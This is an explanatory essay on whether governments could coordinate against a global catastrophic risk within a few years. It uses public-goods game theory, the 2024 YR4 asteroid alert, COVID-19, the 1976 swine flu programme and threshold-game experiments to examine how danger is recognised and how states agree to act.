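# Whether humanity could coordinate against a sudden catastrophic risk with only a few years to act

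## What has to happen within a few years

Global catastrophic risks are dangers that could kill a large part of humanity or wreck living conditions on every continent. The usual examples are asteroid impacts, nuclear war and engineered pandemics. No government rules the whole world, so protection against most of these dangers depends on separate actors, above all states, coordinating their actions to reduce a shared danger. Economists study this problem as the supply of global public goods, and political scientists as the making and keeping of treaties. A smaller field studies the worst cases, including human extinction.

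Could governments and other institutions act together in time if a danger to everyone, or nearly everyone, grew from a first credible sign to the brink of disaster in a few years? Much depends on the window, the time between that first sign and the point after which action can no longer prevent the catastrophe. A "few years" means a window of roughly two to seven years. With much less time, governments can do little beyond using the arrangements they already have, and with much more, ordinary diplomacy begins to have a fair chance.

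A crisis that unfolds in hours or days leaves no time to negotiate a treaty, so any protection has to be built beforehand. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) gives sudden stock price swings set off by trading algorithms as an example of such a fast crisis. The paper adds that how fast is too fast depends on how quickly institutions can respond, which can change. This applies to slower dangers too.

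When a problem lasts for decades, even a successful agreement can lapse. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* recounts how the first commitment period of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, ran out while conferences from Copenhagen in 2009 to Warsaw in 2013 failed to produce a new agreement on emissions. Governments with only a few years to act would not need a long series of treaties, but they would probably have time for only one new agreement, and little time to fix it if the drafters got it wrong.

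### The chain of tasks and its time budget

A joint response to a new danger involves six tasks:

1. Governments recognise the danger. The window opens when the first credible sign appears, even if only a few scientists or one government know of it. During the outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, in 2002 and 2003, Chinese authorities kept the outbreak secret and the disease reached other continents. International rules at the time obliged states to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever.
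2. Somebody settles who must act: one state, a handful, or all of them.
3. Those actors agree on what each will do.
4. The agreement enters into force, which for a treaty means that it starts to bind the states that have ratified it. Treaties usually set a minimum number or weight of ratifications, and a single refusal can hold everything up. When the United States declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, its entry into force came to depend on Russia.
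5. The parties implement it. They pass laws, close plants, train inspectors, or make and deliver a countermeasure (a physical or technical remedy, such as a vaccine or a substitute chemical).
6. They keep the arrangement up through changes of government, disputes and attempts to cheat, for as long as the danger lasts.

A time budget compares the duration of these tasks with the window. Write *W* for the window and *t*₁ to *t*₅ for the time that each task takes from recognition to implementation. If every task has to wait for the one before it, the response comes in time only if

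*W* ≥ *t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃ + *t*₄ + *t*₅.

The sum leaves out upkeep because it begins after the other tasks end, though a lapse in upkeep can bring the danger back. The table below shows the calculation with invented figures and a window of 60 months. In the last column, the parties start implementing the treaty on the day they sign it, rather than waiting until it becomes binding.

| Task | Length in months | Each task waits for the last | Implementation starts at signature |
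|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 12 | 0–12 | 0–12 |
| Deciding who must act | 4 | 12–16 | 12–16 |
| Agreement | 18 | 16–34 | 16–34 |
| Entry into force | 14 | 34–48 | 34–48 |
| Implementation | 24 | 48–72 | 34–58 |

The response now comes two months early instead of a year late, although no task got any faster. The early start also changes which delays matter. In the first schedule, each month that governments cut from ratification brings the finish a month closer. In the second, ratification ends in month 48 but implementation runs until month 58, so speeding up ratification gains nothing, and it could slip by ten months without delaying the finish. The finish date depends on the longest chain of tasks that must wait for one another, which project planners call the critical path.

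Whether two tasks can overlap depends on why one waits for the other. A factory cannot fill vials with a vaccine that nobody has developed, but a government that refuses to spend money until a treaty binds its neighbours could go ahead without that assurance. It would then pay alone for a while, and the work may be useless if the talks fail or end in a different deal. Starting before the danger appears is cheapest, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend standing response capacity and contingency plans that officials can carry out at once. They also want plans that survive the event itself, so a plan for a power cut should not be stored only on a computer.

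The two months to spare in the example are easily lost. If recognition takes fifteen months instead of twelve, the response is late again. If each of five consecutive tasks has an independent 80% chance of finishing on schedule, and nobody can make up lost time, the chance that all five finish on schedule is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. *W* is also a guess, since people often learn when a window closed only afterward, so a plan that fits only the middle estimate may be too slow.

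Realistic estimates of how long steps such as treaty ratification take have to come from the history of actual agreements, even if few of them resemble the case at hand. According to *The Corona-Pandemic*, a game-theoretic paper on COVID-19, serious pandemics are so rare that past outbreaks cannot support statistically significant conclusions, and theory and experiments offer the best guidance. That seems right for questions of motive, but no experiment shows how many months a parliament needs to ratify a treaty.

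### Why states leave the work to others

The slowest tasks in the chain are often slow because somebody has a reason to wait. One reason is the chance to free ride, which means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to provide it. Free riding arises with public goods, which have two properties: one person's use leaves no less for anyone else, and nobody can shut others out. The economist Scott Barrett illustrates both with star-gazing in the opening chapter of *Cross-Cutting Issues* (International Task Force on Global Public Goods, 2006). One person's view of a meteor shower takes nothing from another's, and if somebody dims the street lamps, everyone nearby sees better, including those who did nothing to help.

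A simple example shows how strong the incentive to free-ride can be. Suppose each of ten similar countries can make an effort that costs it 10 and brings a benefit of 3 to every one of the ten, including itself. If all ten make the effort, each ends up with 30 − 10 = 20. A country that stays out while the other nine contribute ends up with 27. Whatever the others do, a country does better by 7 if it stays out, because its own effort costs it 10 and returns only 3. If every country reasons this way, none makes the effort and all end up with zero. Even the prospect of disaster may not change this. *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe* (Barrett, 2016) uses simple game theory to identify circumstances in which rational players make a catastrophe certain although all of them would gain by avoiding it.

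Inside a country, the state solves much of this by force. It collects taxes, drafts soldiers and fines polluters. Nobody holds such powers over countries, and a state can decline to join a treaty it dislikes. The countries in an international arrangement therefore have to enforce it themselves, usually by threatening to punish defectors. According to Barrett's chapter for the Task Force, the punishment must be severe enough that a country does better by cooperating than by defecting and being punished. The threat must also be credible, meaning that the punishers are better off carrying it out.

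Both conditions are easier to meet between two countries than among many. If two neighbours each make an effort that costs 10 and brings 6 to both, each gains 2. If one stops, the other loses 4 by continuing, so everyone can believe it will stop too. In the ten-country example, if one country drops out, the remaining nine still gain 17 each by continuing (27 − 10). They would lose that gain if they all stopped to punish the defector, so the defector can guess that they won't. Barrett sees the same pattern in the Kyoto Protocol, which other countries were willing to implement after the United States had stayed out.

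### Four kinds of task

The ten-country example assumes that contributions add up. In *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that many do not, and compared three rules for turning individual efforts *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on into the amount of protection *X* that everybody gets.

A summed-effort task follows the ordinary rule, under which *X* is the sum of the efforts. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is the standard case, since a tonne avoided counts the same wherever it happens. Countries can free ride as in the ten-country example, and trade can make the problem worse. According to Barrett's chapter, countries that restrict pollution raise their own industry's costs, which gives an advantage to countries that do not, and some of the pollution moves there.

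In a best-shot task, *X* equals the largest single effort, so one capable actor's success protects everyone, as when one country deflects an asteroid. In a weakest-link task, *X* equals the smallest effort, so the attempt succeeds only if the least able or least willing participant does its part. Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link task because one country with the disease could have reinfected the rest.

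Hirshleifer found that voluntary provision falls short by less under the weakest-link rule than under the ordinary sum, and by more under the best-shot rule. A country that shirks a weakest-link task reduces its own protection along with everyone else's, so it can't free-ride. Under the best-shot rule, every country except the leader can do nothing without losing any protection. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested these predictions in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, with participants contributing in turn. The results strongly confirmed the theory under all three rules.

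Barrett, by contrast, treats single efforts as among the easier things to obtain for the same tasks. The two views are compatible once the size of the stakes is considered. Let *C* be the cost of a project that either works or does not, and let *B*₁ be its benefit to the country that gains most. If *B*₁ is greater than *C*, that country has reason to pay for the whole project and may well do so. Barrett's example is the polio vaccine, which researchers in the United States developed with money from a private American charity and which people now use all over the world. If *C* is greater than *B*₁ but smaller than the combined benefit to all countries, the project is worth doing but no country will do it alone. CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, needed a treaty in 1953 to share its costs. For a danger that could destroy a great power along with everybody else, *B*₁ is enormous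 and should usually exceed *C*. The remaining risk is that two capable states each wait for the other, and with so little time, even a temporary standoff could be fatal. Jonathan Anomaly (2009), in a *Book Review* of Barrett's later work, notes that leaders would rather leave the cost to other countries able to bear it.

Weakest-link tasks can also fail because a country is willing to do its part but unable to, a problem that mathematical models of incentives leave out. Barrett notes that some poor countries lacked the means to eliminate smallpox by themselves, although careful study of the economics suggests that they had reason to want it gone. Outside money and staff can fix this, but they add to the time that must be budgeted for implementation.

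The fourth kind, mutual restraint, has its own chapter in Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the book that Anomaly reviewed. Rivals each refrain from something that would give them an advantage if they alone did it, such as building more nuclear weapons. Each would most like to go ahead alone, but would rather both held back than neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma. Restraint overlaps with the other kinds, because sum, best shot and weakest link describe how contributions combine, while restraint describes what the contribution is. Giving up ozone-destroying chemicals, for example, was both a summed effort and a case of mutual restraint. Where one breach is enough to bring on the catastrophe, restraint becomes a weakest-link task. Hirshleifer's mild verdict on such tasks applies less strongly here, because a rival that breaks the agreement may win a war or a market,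 whereas the shirker in his model saves some expense.

### How many states have to agree

The kind of task largely determines who must act, and therefore much of how long agreement will take. A best-shot task needs one capable state, or a small group to share the cost. Other states can be told afterwards, though they may object. A summed-effort task needs enough states to make up most of the total; Anomaly observes that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to matter for the climate. Mutual restraint needs every state that could do the forbidden thing, and that number grows as the technology spreads. It also needs verification, which is how parties check that the others are keeping the agreement.

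A weakest-link task needs every state to take part, so an ordinary treaty, which binds only the states that choose to join, is a poor tool for it. The World Health Organization partly gets around this problem because the regulations its assembly adopts bind every member state that does not explicitly reject them. Barrett suggests that this rule may exist because some disease control is a weakest-link task.

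Real tasks often mix these types. Todd Sandler (2023), in slides for a United Nations audience, lists others, including "weaker link", "better shot" and threshold. A threshold is the level of effort or damage at which the outcome changes from safe to catastrophic. *Global Public Goods*, a survey of the field by Buchholz and Sandler (2021), lists the way contributions combine as one of the properties that affect both how likely a good is to be supplied and what kind of intervention it needs. Four types are probably enough for a first estimate of the time budget, provided that one classifies tasks rather than whole dangers. With polio, for example, developing the vaccine was a best-shot task, while using it to eradicate the disease is a weakest-link task that has gone on for decades.

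### Between prevention and resilience

Coordinated action within the window is only one of the defences against a catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three layers. Prevention makes it less likely that a catastrophe strikes at all. Response keeps a catastrophe that has begun from growing into a global one, at a scale that might threaten the future of civilisation. Resilience lets enough people survive a global catastrophe, and recover from it, for humanity to continue. A danger causes extinction only if it gets through all three, so its probability of doing so is a product,

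*p* = *c* · *g* · *e*,

where *c* is the chance that it causes a catastrophe, *g* the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* the chance that the global catastrophe then ends in extinction. With invented values of 10%, 50% and 2%, *p* is 0.1%. Halving any of the three factors halves *p*, so the sensible question about each layer is how cheaply one can halve the chance of a danger getting through it. Because the cheapest improvements in any layer run out, the three researchers conclude that a large enough budget should usually go to all of them.

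Their use of "response" is narrower than the everyday one because it covers only action taken after damage starts. They count deflecting an asteroid as prevention, since nothing has hit the ground yet. In everyday speech, a response is any joint action after the first credible sign, which includes their response layer and the late part of their prevention layer. The narrow sense is still useful because it separates dangers by when there is time to act. A large asteroid does full-scale damage as soon as it hits, so all the useful years come before impact and *g* is close to 1. A few people at the top of a chain of command can start a nuclear war, which leaves few points at which anyone could interrupt it. An epidemic grows gradually, which gives people more chances to intervene, and while it grows exponentially, an early measure can do far more than a late one.

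Some dangers also weaken the response as they grow. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention those that cut communication or trust between the people who would have to cooperate, and those that do not look dangerous at first, such as a pathogen with a long incubation period. Either kind would make the early steps of a response take longer without adding to the time available.

If there is too little time to prevent the catastrophe, countries can still build resilience to it. This requires less diplomacy, since one country can store food or build shelters without other countries' agreement. A few surviving communities might be enough to prevent human extinction, but they would not protect the billions of people outside them.

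### What counts as success

A signed treaty is easy to observe but is weak evidence of success. In his chapter, Barrett counts cooperation as successful only if countries supply the public good and the world is better off as a result. The Kyoto Protocol met its own conditions for entering into force, but Barrett expected it to make no material difference to greenhouse gas concentrations because the United States had stayed out. His test also rules out cooperation that costs more than the harm it prevents, which matters when the first sign of danger may be a false alarm.

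Averting a catastrophe and reducing it both count as successes, but the value of a partial effort depends on the danger. An asteroid deflected by half the necessary distance still hits. Each case of disease or tonne of pollutant avoided usually does some good, at least until a threshold applies. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that slowing the spread of damage also helps if another measure can eventually stop it. This delay increases *W* in the time budget. In the invented schedule above, where the tasks run one after another and finish in month 72, a window one year longer would have been enough.

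## Recognising the danger early enough

The first sign of a danger is usually weak. A telescope finds an asteroid with a small chance of hitting the Earth, or a few doctors see a pneumonia they cannot explain. Governments that act at once will often spend money and lose goodwill over something that never happens, but waiting for better evidence leaves less time for all the later tasks.

### When weak evidence is enough

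Decision theory offers a simple rule for this choice. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *L* the loss that action would avoid, and *C* the cost of acting, including any harm the action does. Acting is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose a government sees a 3% chance of a disaster, and a $1 billion programme would avoid $100 billion of damage. The expected saving is 0.03 × $100 billion = $3 billion, so the programme is worth funding. In a hundred such cases, about 97 would be false alarms, but the government would spend $100 billion to avoid about $300 billion of damage. The break-even probability is the programme's cost divided by the damage it would avoid (*C*/*L*), here 1%.

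The rule compares acting now with never acting, but officials can usually wait and look again. Suppose that in three months they will know for certain whether the danger is real, and that starting late would forfeit a share *d* of the avoidable loss. Acting now costs *C* whatever happens. Waiting costs nothing if the alarm is false, and *C* + *dL* if it is real. Acting now is then better only if

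*p* × *d* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

With the same figures, the left side is 3*d* billion dollars and the right side is 0.97 billion, so *d* must exceed about a third. The government should therefore start today if three months' delay would ruin half of the programme's effect, but wait if it would ruin a tenth. The danger is equally likely and equally large in both cases, so the government can't decide whether to act from the probability alone.

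Both versions become hard to use when the possible loss is enormous. If *L* is the death of most of humanity, almost any rumour passes the test, so officials still need some minimum standard of evidence. *C* is also easy to underestimate, because a false alarm can make the public less willing to believe the next one.

### An asteroid with thresholds agreed in advance

Astronomers faced this choice in early 2025 over 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across, large enough to devastate a city but not a continent. The case therefore tests how fast people recognise a danger, but it is little evidence of how they would handle a global one.

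Two international groups had prepared for such a discovery. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which NASA coordinates, links observatories and the specialists who calculate orbits. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together space agencies that might have to send a spacecraft. Both had set their thresholds years earlier. According to IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), the network issues a warning when an object larger than about 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025) gives the space agencies' threshold as more than a 1% chance of impact by an object larger than 50 metres.

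The dates below come mainly from *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review NASA ordered afterwards, and IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025).

| Date | Chance of Earth impact in 2032 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | about 0.05% | A survey telescope in Chile discovers the asteroid |
| 27 January 2025 | 1.2% | Three calculation centres agree that the odds have passed 1% |
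| 29 January | 1.3% | IAWN warns the UN's space office and SMPAG |
| 30 January | | The UN's space office notifies member states |
| 18 February | 3.1% | The odds peak |
| 21 February | below 1% | The odds are back under the threshold |
| 24 February | 0.004% | IAWN gives the all-clear |

Every UN member state had the warning three days after the centres agreed, and the whole episode took 59 days. IAWN had never before sent such a warning outside an exercise.

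The odds of an impact rose for two months although the asteroid was never going to hit. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) explained at the time that astronomers expect this. At first they know only that the asteroid will be somewhere within a wide region. If that region is a line a million kilometres long, with the Earth, 12,700 kilometres wide, somewhere on it, and every point is equally likely, the chance of a hit is about 1.3%. If better observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2%. When further observations shorten the line so that it no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops to almost nothing. In mid-January, NASA orbit specialist Davide Farnocchia had already calculated a 70% chance that the figure would pass 1%. Officials therefore knew before the warning that the number was likely to rise and that a rise would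 not by itself mean things were getting worse.

The space agencies met on 5 and 6 February, when the odds were over their threshold, and decided that it was too early to act. Borzych reports that NASA thought serious mission planning could wait until the asteroid faded from view in April or May, with little time lost. In the terms used above, the agencies thought *d* was small. *From impact refugees to deterritorialized states*, by Simó-Soler and Peña-Asensio (2021), argues instead that because the odds are so uncertain, it may be necessary to act as if the impact were certain, to have enough time for the worst case. That is good advice for legal agreements and plans on paper, which are cheap. If the agencies had followed it in building spacecraft, they would have started an expensive programme about three weeks before the danger vanished.

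They were probably right to wait, but they had less time to spare than the possible impact date of 2032 suggests. Once the asteroid faded, ground telescopes could not see it again until 2028. According to *2024 YR4* (2026), a paper that searched old sky images for the asteroid, observations in 2028 would be too late to prepare a mission to redirect it. NASA engineers later sketched a reconnaissance flight that would have left in December 2025 and arrived in February 2027. Brent Barbee, who led that work, said current technology does not allow such a quick mission. If the odds of impact had stayed at 3% or risen, the months between February and May would have mattered a lot.

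Luck also played a part. The telescope in Chile didn't pick up the asteroid until two days after its closest approach. Nobody alerted the operators of the Goldstone radar in California, who were away for the holidays. A radar measurement in the last days of December might have lowered the estimated odds of impact before any warning was needed. The larger radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico, which collapsed in 2020, could have produced within a week the precision that ordinary telescopes took months to reach. In January, wildfires near Los Angeles forced most of NASA's orbit analysts to evacuate, and the work relied heavily on Farnocchia, who was in Idaho. Borzych rightly counts the episode as a success, but a network that depends so much on where one analyst happens to be is not very robust.

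In June 2025, after an Earth impact had been ruled out, the asteroid still had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon, which could have endangered satellites and any people working on or near the Moon. This was higher than the chance of an Earth impact had ever been, but it triggered no warning because the agreed thresholds cover only the Earth. Neither IAWN nor NASA's planetary defence office has instructions to watch for lunar impacts. Astronomers investigated anyway and found two short periods in February 2026 when the James Webb Space Telescope could see the asteroid against enough well-measured stars. Using images taken then, De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues calculated in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) that it will miss the Moon's centre by about 22,900 kilometres, give or take 800. Ground-based telescopes could not have provided this answer until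 two years later.

### COVID-19 and the month after the alarm

A new infectious disease gives governments much less time to wait. Doctors in Wuhan noticed unusual clusters of pneumonia in late December 2019, and the World Health Organization (WHO) learned of them on 31 December. Under the International Health Regulations, the treaty that governs disease alerts, WHO's Director-General can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" after hearing from a committee of outside experts. The committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 but was divided, and the Director-General did not yet declare an emergency. He declared one on 30 January, when countries outside China had reported fewer than 100 cases. By 11 March, when he first called the outbreak a pandemic, they had reported more than 37,000.

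Some of that increase came from wider testing, but delay is still very harmful because infections grow exponentially. If they double every five days, they multiply by 64 in a month, so *d* is close to 1. If a government waits until it is certain about an epidemic, its own hospitals will usually be treating patients by then.

WHO's member states asked for an independent inquiry into what had gone wrong. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, in *COVID-19* (2021), found that doctors had noticed the disease quickly, but the formal steps for notifying and declaring an emergency were much too slow for a fast-moving respiratory virus. It also found that for a month after the January declaration, too many countries chose to "wait and see" when aggressive containment could have forestalled the global pandemic. The panel called February 2020 "a lost month" in a statement that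 UN News reported in *Top COVID probe urges bold overhaul of pandemic prevention measures*.

The panel's finding about February is the more troubling of the two, because governments can shorten a notification procedure by rewriting it. By February, WHO had already raised the highest alarm it then could, and many governments still did little. The declaration allowed WHO to issue recommendations, but it did not commit any government to specific steps by a set date.

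The panel thought faster action would have stopped the pandemic altogether. As evidence, it pointed to the low death tolls in several countries that acted immediately after the declaration, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Experts urge global reform before deadlier pandemic emerges* (2021). Those countries show that early action saved lives where governments tried it. They are weaker evidence that the whole world could have contained the virus, because a few countries that reacted late could have kept reinfecting the others. Some of the countries that acted early had also dealt with SARS or could close their borders more easily than most. Even so, a slower spread would have given hospitals more time and delayed some infections until after vaccines arrived at the end of the year.

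### The 1976 swine flu programme

In 1976 the United States acted early against a pandemic that never came, doing roughly what critics later wished governments had done in February 2020. In early February, a young soldier died of influenza at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Laboratories found that he had carried a swine virus that seemed related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which had killed more than half a million Americans. Blood tests suggested that about 230 soldiers at the base had caught the swine virus.

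Federal health officials feared a new pandemic in the autumn and knew that making enough vaccine would take months. On 24 March, less than two months after the soldier's death, President Gerald Ford announced a programme to vaccinate the entire country. Congress quickly provided the money. Insurers then refused to cover the manufacturers, so Congress had to pass another law in August making the federal government responsible for the claims. Vaccination began on 1 October.

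Officials suspended the programme on 16 December, after about 45 million people, roughly a fifth of the population, had received the vaccine. By then nobody had found the virus spreading outside Fort Dix, and doctors had begun to report cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. Researchers later estimated that there was about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 in all.

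The decision was at least defensible in March. Even a small chance of another 1918 would have justified the cost of making vaccine, and because production was slow, waiting until the virus spread would have lost most of the benefit. The serious mistake was to treat making the vaccine and injecting it as one decision. Joseph Califano, who became health secretary in 1977, asked Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg of Harvard to review the affair. Their 1978 report criticised officials for deciding more than they had to in March and for not planning when to reconsider. The government could have ordered the vaccine in spring, stored it, and started injections only if the virus turned up elsewhere. Vaccine would then have been ready if the virus spread, and most of the harm came from the injections.

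The damage to trust is harder to measure. Writers on vaccination often trace some of the later American distrust of flu vaccines to 1976, though many other things lowered trust in the federal government that decade. David Sencer, who had promoted the programme as head of the federal Centers for Disease Control, lost his job in 1977. His dismissal points to a bias in how officials weigh false alarms against delay. A false alarm can be blamed on one official, whereas responsibility for delay, which may do far more damage, is spread across many offices and countries. An official who thinks about his own career therefore has reason to wait longer than the public interest requires.

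### What shortens recognition

Rules fixed beforehand can correct part of that bias. When the impact odds for 2024 YR4 passed 1%, a written rule required NASA to notify the United Nations, so no official had to decide whether the figure was alarming enough, and nobody could accuse the agency of panic. The rule also helped when staff changed. A new American administration had taken office on 20 January 2025, a week before the odds passed 1%, and according to Borzych its staff did not know the notification procedures. The warnings went out on time because a 2017 NASA directive listed who had to receive them.

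A threshold is useful only if somebody is already measuring. The Chilean telescope was on a routine search, and its operators did not know they had found anything unusual. Scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica through long-running measurements, and Swedish radiation monitors that were already running detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet government had admitted to the accident. Old records can also help rule out a threat. In 2004 the estimated chance that the larger asteroid Apophis would hit Earth briefly reached almost 3%, but the alert ended within days, once astronomers found the asteroid in images from three months earlier (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026, *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*).

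Somebody must also have the authority to announce the danger without the consent of those it embarrasses. IAWN needed agreement among its three calculation centres, which work independently from shared observations, but did not need any government's permission to conclude that an asteroid was coming. WHO, by contrast, depends heavily on what the affected state tells it, and a state that reports an outbreak risks losing trade and tourists. Much of this difference comes from the cause of the danger. If experts can trace a signal to a definite cause, such as an orbit or a virus, governments have less to argue about and can move on to the remedy. But if the cause leads back to somebody's laboratory, factory or neglect, whoever is responsible has reason to hide the evidence. Asteroids are an unusually favourable case because the cause of the danger is easy to establish and nobody is to blame.

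Better monitoring brings more false alarms, at least for a while. NASA expects two new instruments, a space telescope and the Rubin Observatory in Chile, to find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as astronomers find now. Experts whom Borzych interviewed gave guesses ranging from several a year to one a month for how many of these would reach even the lowest warning level. The best defence against alarm fatigue is probably to respond to low-level warnings with cheap measures. Asteroid exercises had assumed that mission planning would begin at the lowest level, but the asteroid 2024 YR4 convinced NASA that this was too soon. The agency has begun testing early alerts to telescope operators at that level, which cost almost nothing and might have brought the Goldstone radar into use for 2024 YR4.

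### Dangers that no rule anticipated

People write fixed triggers for dangers they already know, so the triggers can miss new ones. The health regulations in force during SARS listed three old diseases but not SARS. The asteroid thresholds did not cover impacts on the Moon. For a danger with no precedent, nobody may know what to measure, let alone what level should cause alarm.

Governments answered part of this objection when they revised the International Health Regulations in 2005. The revised rules replaced the short list with four criteria for assessing a health event: its impact on public health is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, there is a significant risk that it will spread across borders, and there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. If an event meets at least two of these, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing it. Because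 the criteria describe consequences, they can cover a disease that nobody has seen before, and COVID-19 plainly met them.

Answering such broad questions takes more judgement, and so more time, than checking a number. A reluctant government can dispute what counts as "serious" or "unexpected", and the expert committee of January 2020 disagreed about whether the same facts amounted to an emergency. Where rule-makers cannot fix a number, they can limit these problems by settling in advance who may call for an assessment, how many days it may take, and which inexpensive steps follow while the experts are still arguing. The objection still holds for a danger that produces no sign anybody is looking for, because none of these measures would help.

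On 1 June 2024 WHO's member states adopted the latest amendments to the International Health Regulations, which create a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". It applies when a communicable disease is spreading widely among countries, or is at high risk of doing so, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and cause major social and economic disruption. The amendments also require each state to name an authority responsible for carrying out the regulations, and they set up a mechanism to help poorer countries find money for this work. They came into force on 19 September 2025, more than four years after the Independent Panel reported. The United States rejected them in July 2025 and left WHO in January 2026.

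A higher level of alarm may help with the problem seen in February 2020, when governments did not take the existing alarm seriously. It is less likely to help with the slow weeks before 30 January, because it does not make the first alarm come sooner. Changing the rules also took so long that a danger with a three-year window would have run its course before the improved rules applied.

The alert system has had mixed results in recent outbreaks. Uganda declared an Ebola outbreak on 30 January 2025, a day after the first known patient died. The Democratic Republic of the Congo declared another on 4 September 2025, 15 days after a hospital admitted the first known patient, and it was over by 1 December, after 64 cases and 45 deaths. Ethiopia confirmed its first outbreak of Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, in November 2025 and declared it over in January 2026. The response to mpox was much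 slower, because WHO did not declare an international emergency until August 2024, although a new strain had begun to spread in eastern Congo around September 2023. Ebola and Marburg frighten people, and laboratories have tests for them, so the quick declarations are weak evidence of how soon governments would recognise an unfamiliar virus with mild early symptoms.

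## Whether a shared danger is enough to make people cooperate

Countries can recognise a danger without agreeing on who will pay to remove it. The threat of catastrophe might discourage free riding, because a country that contributes too little could bring disaster on itself as well as its neighbours. Economists and biologists have tested this idea in laboratories, mostly with students playing for small sums of real money.

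### How a known threshold changes the incentives

In the earlier example, each of ten countries can make an effort that costs it 10 and brings 3 to all ten. Suppose that a catastrophe will also cost every country 20 unless all ten make the effort. If the other nine contribute, the tenth ends up with 30 − 10 = 20 if it joins them and 27 − 20 = 7 if it stays out. Free riding now leaves it worse off, because it would cause the catastrophe. But if the other nine do nothing, the tenth country would spend 10 to get back 3 without preventing the catastrophe, so it should stay out too.

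Each country now does best by doing what it expects the rest to do. Game theorists call this a coordination game. It has two stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Either everybody contributes or nobody does. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, argued that self-interest then holds countries to the agreement, as long as the gain from staying clear of the threshold is very high. Countries would not have to punish defectors, only trust each other enough to act together, which is much easier for diplomats to arrange.

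In the experiment that most later ones copy, the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) put students into groups of six and gave each student 40 euros. In each of ten rounds, a player could make a non-refundable payment of 0, 2 or 4 euros into a climate fund. If the group collected 120 euros, everyone kept the rest of their money. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing the rest, depending on the version of the game.

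Five of ten groups reached the target when the risk of losing the money they had left was 90%, one of ten when it was 50%, and none of ten when it was 10%. A player who pays a fair share of 20 euros in a successful group keeps 20. If nobody pays anything, each player keeps 4 euros on average at the highest risk, 20 at the middle one and 36 at the lowest. The failures at the two lower risks are therefore weaker evidence that people won't cooperate. Groups facing a 10% risk were right to gamble if they cared only about money. Groups facing a 90% risk would have kept more by reaching the target, but half of them still failed.

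Some later groups have done better. In *Cooperative climate action under background risk*, Luo, de Boer and colleagues (2025) reran the game in Bonn with 312 participants, replacing the 90% chance of losing everything with a certain loss of 90%. In this version, 15 of 17 groups reached the target. The group that gave the least raised 116 of the 120 tokens it needed, so its members contributed almost the full amount and still lost most of what they had left. In two other versions, players also faced an unavoidable 20% chance of losing all their money, which represented wars, recessions and other troubles. Success rates there were 88% and 94%, no worse than without the extra risk. This is mildly encouraging for governments that would have to handle a new danger during other crises, though a 20% chance of losing about 5 euros is a poor substitute for the threat of war.

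### When nobody knows where the threshold is

All of these players knew exactly how much they had to raise, which countries facing a real danger seldom know. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg examined what happens when players don't know the amount, with 400 students in groups of ten.

Each player started with 31 euros and could contribute up to 20 poker chips. The first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost 1 euro each. Every chip contributed paid each of the ten players 5 cents. If the group's total fell below a threshold, each player lost 15 euros. Players first proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding. They then contributed once.

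The experiment had four treatments, with ten groups in each. In the first, players knew both the loss and the threshold, which was 150 chips. In the second, they knew the threshold, but the computer drew the loss at random from a known range. In the third, they knew the loss, but the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. In the fourth, both the loss and the threshold were uncertain.

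When players knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided catastrophe, whether or not they knew the size of the loss. When they did not know the threshold, catastrophe was certain in 16 of 20 groups and at least 80% likely in the other four.

The payoffs explain most of this. The table shows what one player can expect, in euros, when the other nine contribute their full share.

| Threshold | The others give | The player gives | Money left after buying chips | Return on the group's chips | Expected loss | Result |
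|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 15 each | 15 | 25.00 | 7.50 | 0 | 32.50 |
| 150 | 15 each | 0 | 31.00 | 6.75 | 15.00 | 22.75 |
| 100 to 200 | 20 each | 20 | 20.00 | 10.00 | 0 | 30.00 |
| 100 to 200 | 20 each | 10 | 30.00 | 9.50 | 1.50 | 38.00 |

With a threshold of 150, a player who gives nothing loses almost 10 euros by doing so. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, only the full 200 chips guarantee safety. But a player who cuts back to ten chips saves 10 euros and raises the chance of catastrophe by only 10 percentage points, for an average gain of 8 euros. If all ten players do this, the group contributes 100 chips, catastrophe is certain, and each player ends up with 20 euros instead of 30.

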